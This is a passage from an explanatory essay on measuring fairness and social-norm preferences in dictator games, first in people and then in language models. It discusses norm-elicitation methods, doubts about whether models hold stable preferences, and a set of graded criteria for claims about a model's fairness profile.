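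A group of 199 people who never played either game rated how socially appropriate each action was. They earned money for matching the most common rating, so they had a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion. On a scale from −1 to 1, a final division of $8 and $2 scored −0.44 when the dictator had given $2 and −0.67 when the dictator had taken $3. The equal split scored 0.87 in the standard game and 0.93 in the bully version.

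Krupka and Weber assumed that dictators care about money and about these ratings:

utility = w × own money + v × appropriateness

The ratings implied that the bully version would produce more equal splits than the standard game, and that more of the remaining dictators would leave the other player with nothing. Both predictions held among 106 new participants. Nine gave away more than half. Among the rest, 37% chose the equal split in the bully version and 17% did in the standard game. Of those who kept more than half, 52% left the other player nothing in the bully version and 40% did in the standard game.

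The fitted weights were 0.656 per dollar for w and 1.858 for v. Dictators were therefore willing to give up 2 × 1.858/0.656, or about $5.66, to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one.

These weights also predicted the direction of the change in List's experiment. Giving nothing was rated −0.75 in his standard game and −0.26 when the dictator could take $1, while the rating of an equal split hardly changed. In Krupka and Weber's statistical model, this difference of 0.49 multiplies the odds of giving nothing instead of half by exp(1.858 × 0.49), or about 2.5. Gifts can therefore vary a great deal even when the weights stay the same.

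Weights from the $10 games predicted too much fair behaviour in List's $5 games, and when Krupka and Weber fitted List's data separately, the price of following the norm was $2.67 instead of $5.66. Each dictator played only once, so the weights describe groups, and a stable rule for a group doesn't show that each member follows a stable rule.

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, confirmed with 751 people that taking seems less appropriate than giving when the outcome is the same. About half of the participants who used Krupka and Weber's method misunderstood the task at first. Asking people how appropriate each action was best predicted the original dictators' choices, so this simpler method may be good enough for dictator games.

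Researchers could apply the same design to a language model. People would rate the possible actions in, say, twenty situations. The researchers would then fit the two weights to the model's choices in ten of them and use those weights to predict its choices in the other ten. Researchers can give the same model every situation, each in a fresh session, so the weights would describe that model and not a group. The ratings should come from people, because if the model supplied them too, a good fit would show only that its ratings agree with its choices.

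### Unstable models or poor instruments

Khan and colleagues are sceptical that surveys reveal stable preferences in language models. They studied whether models share the values of particular cultures, but their argument applies to fairness too. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, none of which is a leading model now.

One study reversed the answer options on 180 opinion questions, or asked models for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between people's answers in 15 countries. Layout could therefore matter more than a typical difference between countries. Results on a few cultural dimensions were also a poor guide to the rest, but this was true of the human data as well, so it doesn't set models apart from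 people.

Khan and colleagues re-examined the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives unequally. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, using either a four-point scale that forced a preference or a five-point scale with a neutral option. The forced scale produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to how researchers ask for them.

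The same result supports the reply that some instability comes from poor instruments. A question that forces a choice between equally good options will record a preference even if the model has none. On this reading, GPT-4o's view was stable and the forced scale distorted it. But the neutral option can mislead too, because a model might choose it every time despite having a slight preference, or to avoid sensitive comparisons. Varying the number of lives on each side would show how large a difference it takes to move the model away from neutral.

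Forced choices are a problem for measuring rejection thresholds, because accepting and rejecting are about equally attractive at the threshold. They can't explain unstable dictator offers, since the dictator can usually name any amount. Those offers could still be unstable because of other faults in the instrument, such as rules the model misreads or answer fields it confuses.

Blaming unstable answers on the instrument, like attributing them to context, can explain very little unless it makes a testable prediction. The prediction here is that a better instrument, chosen beforehand, will make the answers more stable. If offers still vary after the model has passed a comprehension test and can answer freely, the variation probably comes from the model. Users don't write carefully tested prompts, so a model whose offers depend on layout will be unpredictable in practice whatever the cause.

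Khan and colleagues accept that models' preferences may be stable in specific circumstances. They recommend that researchers register their experiments in advance and search for changes that overturn their own results.

### What each level of evidence supports

Lin argues that stronger claims about a model need more evidence. This suggests judging a fairness profile by a series of criteria instead of a single test.

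| Criterion | What the researcher has to show | What the researcher can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Fresh runs of one prompt give similar answers | This prompt usually produces an offer of about 50 |
| Invariant | Answers stay within a stated margin when wording, layout or option order changes | The model offers about 50 in this game |
| Lawful | A rule stated beforehand predicts offers when relevant facts change | The model follows this rule in situations of this kind |
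| Predictive | Results from the game improve predictions of choices in other tasks | The model has a fairness preference that extends to those tasks |
| Tied to a version | The report names the version and settings, and someone repeats the tests after an update | The claim holds for the versions tested |

The first four criteria build on one another. If a model's answers aren't repeatable, a researcher can't tell whether a new wording affected them. If irrelevant changes move the offers by 20 points, a 10-point fall after a relevant change is weak evidence that the change had an effect. The last criterion applies to all the others.

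A program that always printed "50" would be perfectly repeatable and invariant, but it would fail the lawful criterion in the game where the recipient already has $30, because an equal outcome requires the dictator to give 20% of their money. So identical offers across many wordings of one game support a claim about that game, but not a claim that the model prefers equality.

A measured profile should predict a model's choices in other tasks, and agreement between similar tests does not show that it does. Jung and colleagues found that scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality correlated with each other roughly as psychological theory predicts. But models with higher sexism or racism scores tended to show less of that bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods.

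The criteria also help separate the model from the character it plays. A researcher who has used only one system prompt should name that prompt in the claim. A claim about the model itself requires the result to hold across several characters whose descriptions don't mention generosity or greed. If offers vary predictably with the character, the rule describing the model's offers should include the character.

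All these claims are about behaviour. Ye and colleagues use psychological terms for language models to mean systematic patterns of response, without assuming an inner state behind them. The claim that a model cares about fairness does assume such a state. Lin describes a causal theory of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. To meet this standard, researchers would have to find something inside the model that represents fairness, change it, and show that offers change as predicted in both games and other tasks.

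Many users don't need the strongest claim. A company that always sends one fixed prompt to a stored copy of a model may need only repeatable answers. If its customers write their own messages, it also needs evidence that the answers are invariant to wording. If the model negotiates over different goods with different people, the company also needs a rule that predicts the model's offers in those negotiations.
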